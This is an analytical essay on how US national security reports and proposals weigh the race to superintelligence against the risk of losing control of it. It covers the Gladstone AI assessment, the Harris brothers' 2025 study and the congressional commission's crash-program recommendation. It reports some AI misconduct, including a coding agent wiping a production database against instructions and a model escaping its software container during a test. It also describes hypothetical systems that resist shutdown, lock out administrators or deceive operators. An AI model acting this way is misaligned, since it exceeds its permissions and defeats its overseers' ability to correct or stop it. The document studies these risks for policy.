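# Loss-of-control risk in national security reports and deterrence proposals for superintelligence

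## Two claims about superintelligence and national security

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. National security specialists make two claims about it. One is that the first state to build it may gain a lead its rivals can never close. The other is that whoever builds it may be unable to control it, in which case no one would hold the lead. The same documents often contain both claims. A government that believes both has reason to hurry to gain the lead, but also to slow down to avoid losing control.

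### Terms

Few official documents use the word superintelligence. Officials write instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ordinarily sets a lower bar: AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Official usage tends to stretch the term to include superintelligence. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, effectively equated the two when it described AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Jim Mitre's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee from a vice president of the research organisation RAND, uses AGI for both human-level and superhuman AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual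 defence authorization act, orders the Pentagon to prepare for AGI without defining it.

A first-mover advantage is whatever a state gains by building a technology before a rival does. A decisive advantage is a much larger lead, one that lets a state impose its will on its rivals lastingly. As an example of what AGI might bring, Mitre described a tool so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that one strike disables the enemy's means of striking back. This would be decisive only if the enemy could not recover or catch up. Mitre also told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

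States that expect a decisive advantage can be driven to race for it even if the advantage is not real. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to states' belief in an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage".

### Loss of control, and a scale for it

Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system whose actions cause serious harm. Writers disagree about how severe the situation must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, applies the term only where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines it more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down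 a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that broad definitions technically cover even trivial cases, such as a chatbot getting round a guardrail.

Control also differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, observe that alignment is sufficient but not necessary for control, because good safeguards might contain a misaligned system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly gives three conditions for losing control: a system able to undermine its overseers, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives it the chance. The third condition depends on people, who may choose the setting in a hurry.

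In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research tried to clarify what "loss of control" means by examining what researchers describe when they use the phrase. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They placed each scenario on two axes: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

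Stix and colleagues sorted events into three bands. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. One of their examples is a coding agent that wiped a production database after being told to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to stop. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the system resists removal while people take the machines offline. Strict loss of control is maximal and permanent, which in their sample means human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. They inferred that researchers do not use the phrase "loss of control" for anything that had happened by 2025.

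The threshold that separates a deviation from the other categories comes from US emergency planning. For the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), officials listed "national-level events", incidents that could test the whole country's preparedness, and gave many of them a minimum size. An earthquake or a flood qualified at $100 million in direct losses, and a cyberattack on data at $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion figure, the highest on the list, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. Their least costly scenario comes to about $30 billion, so all 12 are well above the threshold. Such a threshold might be useful in practice, because Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear point at which an incident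 should trigger an emergency response.

Still, the borrowed threshold fits only loosely. The department declined to convert deaths into dollars, and it treated a single death as enough to meet the threshold for a cyberattack with physical effects. Stix and colleagues express all harms in dollars, including extinction, which they value at about $550 trillion. The department also counted only events with a distinct beginning and end, whereas Stix and colleagues warn that control may be lost with no identifiable moment when it happens. The scale's two axes measure the same thing, because Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both. The scale is useful for distinguishing a mishap from a catastrophe, but it includes no estimate of how likely either is.

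### When the two claims conflict

The two claims conflict only if hurrying makes loss of control more likely, so a government that accepts both should not necessarily slow down. Let V be what a state gains by finishing first, and L what it loses if a superintelligence escapes control. If hurrying raises the chance of finishing first by *a* and the chance of losing control by *d*, it is worthwhile whenever *a*V is greater than *d*L. If *d* is zero, hurrying is worthwhile however large L is, because the risk is the same at either speed and hurrying still improves the state's chance of finishing first.

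The worse a loss of control would be, the less haste has to raise its risk before racing becomes a mistake. If hurrying improves a state's chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points, and losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good, which is possible for a bounded loss, then hurrying is a mistake only if it raises the risk by more than 30 points. If the loss is extinction, and the government considers that a thousand times worse than winning is good, any increase above 0.03 percentage points is enough. Two officials can therefore agree about the effects of haste but disagree about racing because one is thinking of a ruined power grid and the other of human extinction.

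This sum is crude. *d* has to stand for the chance that anyone loses control, since an uncontrolled system could cause harm across borders. A state that expects its rival to rush regardless may think its own restraint would do little to reduce that chance. If a state's rush provokes its rival to rush too, *d* is larger than the state's own engineers would report. And a state far enough ahead could use part of its lead for safety work, so an early sprint might even lower the danger.

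Two arguments from incentives suggest that *d* is usually above zero, though neither estimates its value. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, competition may push those who deploy AI to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop, such as limits on a system's permissions. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars between lesser powers make states more likely to deploy misaligned systems, and to do so where people would struggle to notice or stop the problem.

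### Danzig's warning of 2018

The problem predates the large language models behind today's chatbots. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, raised it with the US military in *Technology Roulette*, a May 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He wrote about AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems, but not superintelligence. He granted that the military had strong reasons to seek technological superiority, but wrote that superiority "is not synonymous with security". The usual argument for superiority is that it strengthens deterrence, but deterrence discourages attacks and does not prevent accidents.

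Danzig also did not expect a lead to last. Rivals copy a new technology soon after it appears, and they are likely to have lower safety standards and less money to spend on meeting them. Each American advance therefore leads to more complicated systems interacting with one another, many of them run by less careful operators. This source of *d* is separate from cutting corners at home, because even a careful leader raises the danger by giving others something to copy.

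He also doubted the standard reassurance that a human would stay "in the loop" and approve each decision. If the machine supplies all the information, he told Breaking Defense in *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), it is unwise to rely on the human as much as one would like. He compared this to 1914, when the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia alone and his generals answered that the mobilisation plans were too intricate to change. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises a similar doubt. It describes human supervision of autonomous weapons turning into rubber-stamping once the machines outpace the people watching them.

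Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents, to design systems with failure in mind, and to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties, but he did not advise it to slow down. The argument about haste became prominent a little later. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would lead everyone to rush out unsafe systems, and that nobody need fear a robot uprising. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) repeats the warning about cutting corners but denies that an AI arms race exists.

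### Misuse and ordinary failure

Danzig used "loss of control" to cover accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage. Defence documents use the phrase even more loosely. Stix and colleagues found it applied to an enemy seizing a weapon, leaked information and mishaps in air combat. People also regularly use it for at least two other dangers, which have different implications for a race.

Misuse occurs when a person intends harm and AI helps cause it by doing what the person asks. Mitre's example is a "malicious mentor" that guides a non-expert through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.

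Ordinary failure is harm that nobody intends, from a system that people can still switch off. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile and shot it down, killing both crewmen, because the operator did not override it in time. The Army ordered its batteries out of automatic mode, but one unit then misunderstood an order, turned the mode back on, and killed a US Navy pilot. The faults lay in the software, the training and the chain of command, and the battery did not act to keep itself running, as a system beyond control might.

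These categories overlap, because cases with human causes can still end with nobody in charge. Somebody could instruct an AI system to undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also allows for people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, and for AI systems gradually gaining economic and governmental influence.

The distinction matters because a state that fears misuse can still race if it guards its models well, and a state that fears ordinary failure can still race if it is willing to accept some accidents. Only loss of control threatens to deprive the winner of the advantage it raced for. Mitre treated the dangers separately in his testimony. In remarks that NSI (2025), a research company, summarised under the same title, he warned that progress on one danger could make another worse.

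### Who writes the documents

Government funding for a contractor's report, such as the assessment that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department, does not mean the government endorses the report. *Strategic Latency and Warning* (Davis, Gac and Nacht, 2016), a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, carries a typical notice that a government agency sponsored the work and that neither the government nor the company that runs the laboratory vouches for its accuracy.

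The U.S.-China commission has more official standing because its job is to advise Congress. Its top recommendation in 2024, which Congress was free to ignore, was a Manhattan Project-style crash program to build AGI.

Think tanks hold no government office. RAND peer-reviews its research reports, including the one by Somani and colleagues, but says they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. Mitre's testimony gave only his own views. Such authors do have access to officials. According to CNAS's announcement, Danzig launched his report alongside a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from two government research agencies. Open Philanthropy had paid for the work and then recommended another $400,352 so that he could present its ideas to officials at home and abroad. Private authors also proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in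 which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

Section 1535 required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, with a report due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the only procedural requirements are the report and a meeting every three months, and that the law provides no dedicated staff or budget. At the end of June 2026, they could find no public sign that the committee existed.

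### Three grades of traction

The self-defeat claim is that racing to superintelligence leaves the racing state less secure, even if it finishes first. Its traction, or how far people have accepted it, matters most here and has three levels. At the lowest level, people mention the claim. At the middle level, they change their recommendations because of it, and at the highest, governments change what they do because of it.

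A document can mention loss of control and still give it little weight. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo on military AI which, as Basumallik and colleagues quote it, holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Frelinger and Mueller reach or come near the middle grade, since they advise the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race but do not ask anyone to restrict the pace. Section 1535 is harder to place. It is a government action that directs the Pentagon to study how commanders could override an AI system, but nothing in it slows development. A government can act on the fear of losing control and still keep racing.

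## The assessment commissioned by the US State Department

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation invited bids for a report on the risks of advanced AI. The bureau already dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and had to decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the contract. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that the contract was worth $250,000.

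Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) delivered their plan, *Defense in Depth*, to the bureau on 26 February 2024, and Gladstone published it that March. Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers who had run an AI start-up, and Mark Beall had worked at the Defense Department. They spent 13 months on the plan and talked to more than 200 people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI labs. The first page has the usual disclaimer that the views are not the government's. A State Department official confirmed to CNN's Matt Egan that the department had commissioned the work, but the department did not reply when TIME asked whether AI had been added to the bureau's list.

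### Two dangers with one cause

Harris and colleagues define AGI as AI that can outperform humans in every economically or strategically relevant domain, which is close to what others call superintelligence. They focus on two dangers from such systems and their forerunners: weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is the use of AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. It includes a foreign power stealing an American model and using it against the United States. They define loss of control as a failure of alignment in which a system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

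This definition leaves out bounded loss of control, which people could eventually stop, and cases where alignment does not fail. In *On the Gladstone Report*, a long review, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2024) objected to the second omission. He expected competition to push people into handing power to AI systems that work exactly as intended, because anyone who held back would lose out.

The evidence for weaponization was partly observational. No AI system in early 2024 could carry out a catastrophic attack by itself, but the assessment noted how cheaply users could remove a model's safety guardrails once they had its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone could check this on a model whose weights were published.

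The authors relied on theory to assess loss of control. They argued, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, that a misaligned AGI is dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer". It finds strategies its developers never thought of, and for most goals the effective strategies probably include gaining power. Such a system might therefore prevent people from switching it off, take control of its surroundings or deceive its operators, even if it had no hostile aim to begin with. According to Mowshowitz, the authors conceded that the degree of risk was uncertain and that direct evidence was lacking either way. Yet they also made a claim, quoted by TIME, that is strong for one based only on theory, that AI built with current techniques could behave "adversarially to human beings by default".

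The assessment attributes the risks of weaponization and loss of control to competition between labs. The company that builds AGI first may take most of the economic reward, so every lab has an immediate incentive to scale up its systems and little incentive to pay for safety or security measures that earn nothing. Poor security makes it easier to steal the systems and weaponize them, and neglecting safety research makes loss of control more likely.

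Harris and colleagues describe a race between companies, naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A government can bind all the companies on its territory with one law, so that none has to fear its domestic rivals will keep racing while it slows down, but no one can bind all governments this way. Harris and colleagues also discuss a race between states, but as something that might follow if AI technology kept spreading.

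### The plan in order

The plan has five "lines of effort", ordered so that quick executive action would allow time for legislation, and American law would come before a treaty.

The interim safeguards cover the first one to three years. An "AI Observatory" would keep the government informed about the field, an interagency task force would oversee temporary safety rules for developers, and the government would tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips. The authors suggested that the government explore tying export licences to on-chip technology that reveals whether a chip is being used in a large training run. For legal authority, they looked to existing statutes such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry, but they acknowledged that these might not apply. In that case, they proposed asking the labs to comply voluntarily, which Mowshowitz doubted would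 work.

The assessment next recommends that agencies prepare by forming working groups, training their staff, writing contingency plans and agreeing on the warning signs of an AI emergency. Gladstone's business includes training officials, so the company stood to gain from that part of its advice. A later think-tank framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, shows what such warning signs could look like. It has five levels, the lowest of which means no indicators. Level 1 means that signs of loss of control have appeared only in research or testing, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem.

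Under the plan, the government would also fund research on AI safety and security, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI, and would develop standards for labs to follow.

Congress would carry out most of the fourth line of effort, from about the fourth year on. It would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to make rules and license AI development, and would make developers liable, in some cases criminally, for harm their systems cause. Emergency powers would range from suspending one company's licence to halting development across the industry, and companies could sue for their losses if a halt proved unjustified. The assessment also proposed that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty.

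The international regime comes last and consists of a treaty to put the same safeguards into international law, an International AI Agency to verify that states comply, and an arrangement with allies to control the supply chain.

### The AI breakout timeline

Harris and colleagues express how strict the rules should be in terms of an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the current state of the art. Nuclear experts use a similar measure for how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb. A longer timeline gives the government more warning, but it requires limits on smaller amounts of computing power, which burdens more companies. Harris and colleagues give the example of rules under which training an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would take 18 months even on worst-case assumptions.

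By an outside estimate that Mowshowitz cites, training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Spread over 18 months, that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or roughly 450 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at their full rated speed. By this rough calculation, which is not the assessment's own, a regulator who wanted 18 months' warning would have to know about every cluster larger than that. If better algorithms halved the computation needed to train a model like GPT-4, the same 450 chips could do it in nine months, and the regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 225 chips to restore the 18 months' warning.

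The authors acknowledged that controlling AI through computing power might become impractical if algorithms kept improving. As one possible remedy, they suggested blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable.

They also set out tiers based on the number of operations used in training. Mowshowitz thought the structure was sensible but the thresholds were far too low, and he proposed his own.

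| Tier | What it would mean | Example in the plan | Mowshowitz's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Developers test how capable the model is | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | Developers must protect the weights and not publish them | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ |
| 4 | Too risky to develop for now | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ |

These figures would have put GPT-4 in the forbidden tier, though TIME described the example cap as just above the level of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. One of the authors replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were only meant to illustrate how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said readers would treat the examples as proposals anyway, so the authors should have picked numbers they would defend.

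The breakout timeline is a better guide to weaponization risk than to loss-of-control risk, because it measures how fast others, such as terrorists or hostile states, can catch up with the leading developers. It doesn't show whether those developers will be able to control their own next model. Only the ban at the top tier addresses that risk, and the assessment had no measurement of controllability from which to derive where the ban should start.

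### Slowing down at home and staying ahead abroad

If the United States limits its own labs, another country may overtake it. Mowshowitz found three answers to this objection in the plan. First, most AI work would fall below the thresholds and continue as before. Second, where the rules did slow a company down, the authors accepted the delay, because a company that moves fast by risking catastrophe makes everyone else bear that risk. Third, tighter security would help the United States compete, since a lead is worth little if rivals can steal the models.

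The point about theft should persuade even someone who cares only about beating China, but it justifies guarding the labs, not capping what they train. A cap also requires a way to hold back everyone else, and the authors proposed to do this by controlling chips. They suggested that regulating chips might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. They also recognised that overregulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers and so weaken America's control of the supply chain.

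The plan puts domestic licensing before the treaty, so American companies could spend years under a cap that did not bind their foreign competitors. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why China would sign the treaty or what would happen if it refused. He expected the example thresholds to seriously damage American competitiveness, although he thought developers would mostly move to Britain and other friendly countries rather than to China. The plan would lower the chance of losing control, and chip controls are supposed to preserve the United States' chance of finishing first despite this restraint, but the plan gives no figure for either effect.

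### What two hundred conversations can establish

In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said he and his co-authors had sought out sceptics as well as concerned researchers, and had talked to executives, policy staff and the people who build the models. They also held workshops where weapons experts from across the government challenged their analysis and recommendations.

The authors chose whom to approach and already knew many of the field's main contributors personally, so the 200 conversations can't be treated as a survey. One author told TIME, in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, that the level of concern "is difficult to overstate". Mowshowitz noted that the passage on the labs' lack of safeguards rests on three people, and that a sceptic could fairly assume they were the three most worried of the 200. He wanted to know what share of those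 asked thought their lab was unprepared.

An interview with one honest witness is enough to establish that an event happened. In one account, a major lab tested newly enhanced AI agents, whose abilities it did not understand well, without monitoring or controls. Anonymity protects such a witness from an employer, but it also prevents outsiders from asking the lab for its side or judging how dangerous the test was. Mowshowitz thought the risk at the time was probably minimal but that the test set a bad precedent.

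No one, however, has witnessed a superintelligence escaping control, so insiders can only offer forecasts about it. The assessment reports that people who were asked about the chance of AI causing a catastrophe with "global and irreversible" effects during 2024 gave figures from 4% to 20%. No such catastrophe occurred, but this is weak evidence about which figures were more accurate, because a year without one had a 96% chance under the lowest estimate and an 80% chance under the highest. Forecasts about superintelligence are even harder to check because they usually have no date.

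In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers, using questions that others can repeat. Fortune (2026) reports that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The narrower question produced the higher estimate, which suggests that such estimates depend a good deal on wording. There is now firmer evidence that worry inside the labs is widespread. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow automated AI development. This makes Gladstone's account of the mood inside the labs more credible, but it does not establish whether the employees are right about the danger.

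### Reception and fate

Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. Existing policy used computing thresholds to trigger extra monitoring and regulation, not to prohibit anything. He also wondered whether a ban on publishing model weights would drive open-source developers to Europe. Edouard Harris replied that the authors had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives, but that no one can take back a model once it is public. His reply explains why a ban would be useful if it worked, but doesn't answer whether developers would move to avoid it.

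Other readers judged the report's warnings separately from its proposals. David Bader, who directs a data science institute in New Jersey, saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, and thought the plan was good, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Mowshowitz shared most of the authors' fears and favoured acting, but complained that they had not addressed the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments tend to do it badly and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage.

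Gladstone AI later issued a policy guide for Congress based on the plan. Washington has since been more receptive to restricting rivals and studying the danger than to restricting American labs. WorldECR's *AI ‘Action Plan’ paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025) reported that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought wider chip controls with allies. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists incident response and research on AI control among the administration's proposals. But the administration's plan favoured deregulation, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 3* (2025), and criticised international efforts to govern AI. Gladstone deserves little credit for the overlap between the two plans, because other groups were asking for the same things.

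### The superintelligence project of 2025

The Harris brothers published their next major study, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), in April 2025, after the U.S.-China commission had recommended a crash program to build AGI. They asked how a government-backed effort could succeed and what could go wrong. They interviewed more than 100 people, this time including special forces operators and former intelligence officers, and blacked out parts of the text.

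Harris and Harris still feared losing control of AI, and they now had test results as well as theory to support that fear. In one case, an OpenAI model broke out of its software container to complete a hacking exercise. The 12 current or former lab researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10% and 80%, and rarely lower. Many had raised their estimates over the past year. Researchers with a financial stake in the labs gave much the same answers as those without one, which Harris and Harris took as evidence that the concern was sincere. Twelve people are too few to show that, and the range of estimates is so wide that it is compatible with almost any policy except ignoring the problem.

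The remedy changed, and the top priority was now to "establish and maintain a substantial lead" over China. The United States would delay Chinese progress, secure its own labs against theft, and only then advance towards a superintelligence it could control. Harris and Harris argued that a lead also protects against loss of control, because a country that is further ahead has more time to develop the tools for control. But they warned that if the United States came very close to superintelligence before those tools existed, pushing on "could create more problems than it solves".

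They did not advise simply going faster, because they believed China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. In their view, the United States therefore had no real lead to lose, and progress in an unsecured lab might strengthen China before it reached American security agencies. This argument is a version of the self-defeat claim based on theft instead of loss of control, and it resembles Danzig's worry that rivals copy whatever the leader builds.

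The international treaty that had been the end point of the 2024 plan fared worst. Harris and Harris now reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They would accept only agreements that technology could verify without trust, for example through tamper-proof monitoring on chips, and they thought such technology was years away.

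The brothers still proposed some restraint. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would probably all have to approve the riskiest training runs, and the project would need to be able to stop if the evidence suggested that control was too difficult. Better intelligence on China might even give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all. But the brothers also said they were optimistic that researchers could solve control "well enough" for such a project, and wrote that America could not let fear of failure hold it back. They gave little reason for this optimism beyond the talent of the people working on the problem, and it fits poorly with the estimates they had collected.

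Delaying China could make loss of control more likely. Harris and Harris acknowledged that planting hidden flaws in a rival's models might set off dangerous behaviour in those models, or an escalation that neither side could stop. They expected China to speed up and attempt sabotage of its own once it detected an American project, though they doubted it could push much harder than it already was. The 2025 plan would gain time for safety work largely by sabotaging China, which can retaliate, whereas the 2024 plan would have done so mainly by restraining American companies, which have to obey American law.

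## The congressional commission's call for a crash program

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published its annual report on 19 November 2024. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists ten key recommendations, the first of which is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Nine months earlier, Gladstone AI had given the State Department nearly the opposite advice, which was to restrain the labs.

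The recommendation, about 130 words long, asks Congress to fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asks the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating" to items the project needs, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders first. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball concluded that the rating could cover every processor Nvidia sells, capacity in existing data centres, the labs' models and even electrical transformers. The government could not seize private property, but Ball thought it would come close to commanding any economic resource it judged necessary. The rating system is based on the Defense Production Act, the law that Harris and colleagues had hoped to use to restrain the labs.

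The recommendation contains no budget, deadline or safety condition. It also does not provide for protecting the work from theft, which became a priority for Harris and Harris five months later. The goal is also unclear, because the commission's definition combines AGI with superintelligence and is inconsistent. A system that only matched people would meet the first half of the definition but not the second. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained that it was hard to know what achieving such a thing would mean.

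### How the commission gathers evidence

Congress created the USCC in October 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. It has 12 members and a staff of about 20. In 2024 the commissioners heard 59 witnesses at six public hearings, received open and classified briefings, and visited Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands. All 12 voted for the final report, so the idea of a race to AGI was acceptable to both parties' appointees, which carries some weight in Washington. But they were voting on ten chapters and 32 recommendations at once, so the vote doesn't show how closely any of them had examined the AGI recommendation.

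The USCC analyses AI in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter that also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The chapter draws on published sources, conversations with experts and a single USCC hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). At that hearing, the AI testimony from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered Chinese investment, the institutions behind commercial AI, and how Beijing governs the technology.

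Hearings and open sources can establish a good deal about what China builds, buys and subsidises. They are less reliable on what its leaders intend, and the commission had little direct access to those leaders. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article by a Chinese news site that draws on Reuters, reports that the commissioner Michael Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the first in seven years, and complained of a cold reception. Denis Simon, an analyst quoted in the article, said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder, and sees little to gain from letting technology executives talk to it candidly. No witness could have testified to what a superintelligence would do for the country that owned it, because nobody has built one.

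### What the report's own text supports

The commission's analysts wrote that a country that led in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, would tip the balance of power in its favour, and that leadership in AI could reshape that balance worldwide. But they never connected this to AGI or explained why such a lead would last. Ball found that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appear nowhere in the report's nearly 800 pages outside the recommendation. He suspected that some of the authors had added the recommendation late to test reactions to it.

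The USCC's findings on the competition with China gave no obvious cause for alarm. The United States led in advanced chips, computing power and models. One estimate put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Industry insiders thought Chinese generative models were at least a year behind, and the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba put the gap at two years. Some analysts, however, judged that the best Chinese models matched GPT-4 on certain measures by June 2024. A country that is ahead may still have reason to speed up, but the USCC needed to explain why, and it did not do so in the chapter.

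The chapter does contain evidence against a state-led program. The analysts blamed China's state-led approach for waste, and cited researchers who had found that most of Beijing's public-private investment funds suffer from unrealistic goals and incompetent management. The chapter's closest parallel to the Manhattan Project is Project 596, China's effort to build an atomic bomb, which the analysts offered as an early example of Chinese techno-nationalism. The commission could reply that the United States would hire private companies instead of running everything itself, but a government that decides who gets the chips is still doing some central planning.

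On the day of publication, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter doesn't support this. The analysts described China's aims as leading the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, spreading AI through traditional industries, and overtaking the United States militarily. They cited a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38% of those, and command and control for 4%. The analysts warned that these figures predated ChatGPT.

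Lovely checked the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, the source of the 2030 goal, and found a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry, or about $138 billion at the exchange rate the commission used. That target suggests an ambition to build a large industry rather than a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. A 2017 plan is poor evidence of what Beijing wanted in 2024, but later testimony supports the same reading. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to use. Chinese companies may have other ambitions, but the 2024 report gives no reason to prefer Helberg's account.

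The chapter's treatment of AI does not mention loss of control. The analysts discussed AI safety briefly, as a matter of diplomacy. Beijing attended the British summit on AI safety in 2023 and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024, but showed little willingness to limit its military uses of AI. The analysts came closest to the question of control in a passage on the Chinese armed forces, where they noted that China's leaders may not want to cede decisions to machines, that AI trained without data from real wars could give officers false assessments, and that AI could hasten a crisis. They mostly treated these ordinary failures and worries about delegation as reasons why China might hold back, and did not ask whether the United States should hold back for the same reasons.

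Lovely also found some basic mistakes. The analysts referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that the commission made a wartime effort to build AGI its top recommendation without having a specialist check the draft. They do not affect the figures on chips or contracts, and a person can understand why AGI would matter without knowing the version numbers.

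### How the commissioners defended it

In February 2025 Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, discussed the proposal with Axios. Kuiken, who had brought the idea to his colleagues, said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The interviewer asked how the commission had accounted for the danger that people could lose control. Kuiken answered that most people would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront and discuss.

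This answer compares an AGI under American control with one under Chinese control. The question was about an AGI that neither government controls, and preferring democracy to dictatorship does not help with that. Kuiken argued for the value of finishing first (V) but left out how much haste raises the danger (*d*). Schriver made a similar argument about regulation. He did not think the Trump administration was completely opposed to rules for AI, and said he would worry more if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

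Kuiken made a better argument when he told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might at any time turn out to be further along than they thought, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. If a rival would hide its progress and the United States would find out too late, then waiting for proof is a mistake, and the thin evidence in the report matters less. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this argument some support a few weeks before the interview, when it released a model close to the best American ones. Only months earlier, the commission had quoted estimates that put China one or two years behind.

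The same reasoning applies to control. An advanced AI system might also turn out to be more dangerous than its developers thought, and they might find out too late. Anyone who wants to take precautions against China without waiting for proof needs to explain why precautions against loss of control should wait. DeepSeek's success showed that a Chinese company could move quickly, but not that the Chinese state had staked its future on AGI. A public American crash program might give Beijing a reason to do so. *The Manhattan Trap* developed this objection into a general case against racing.

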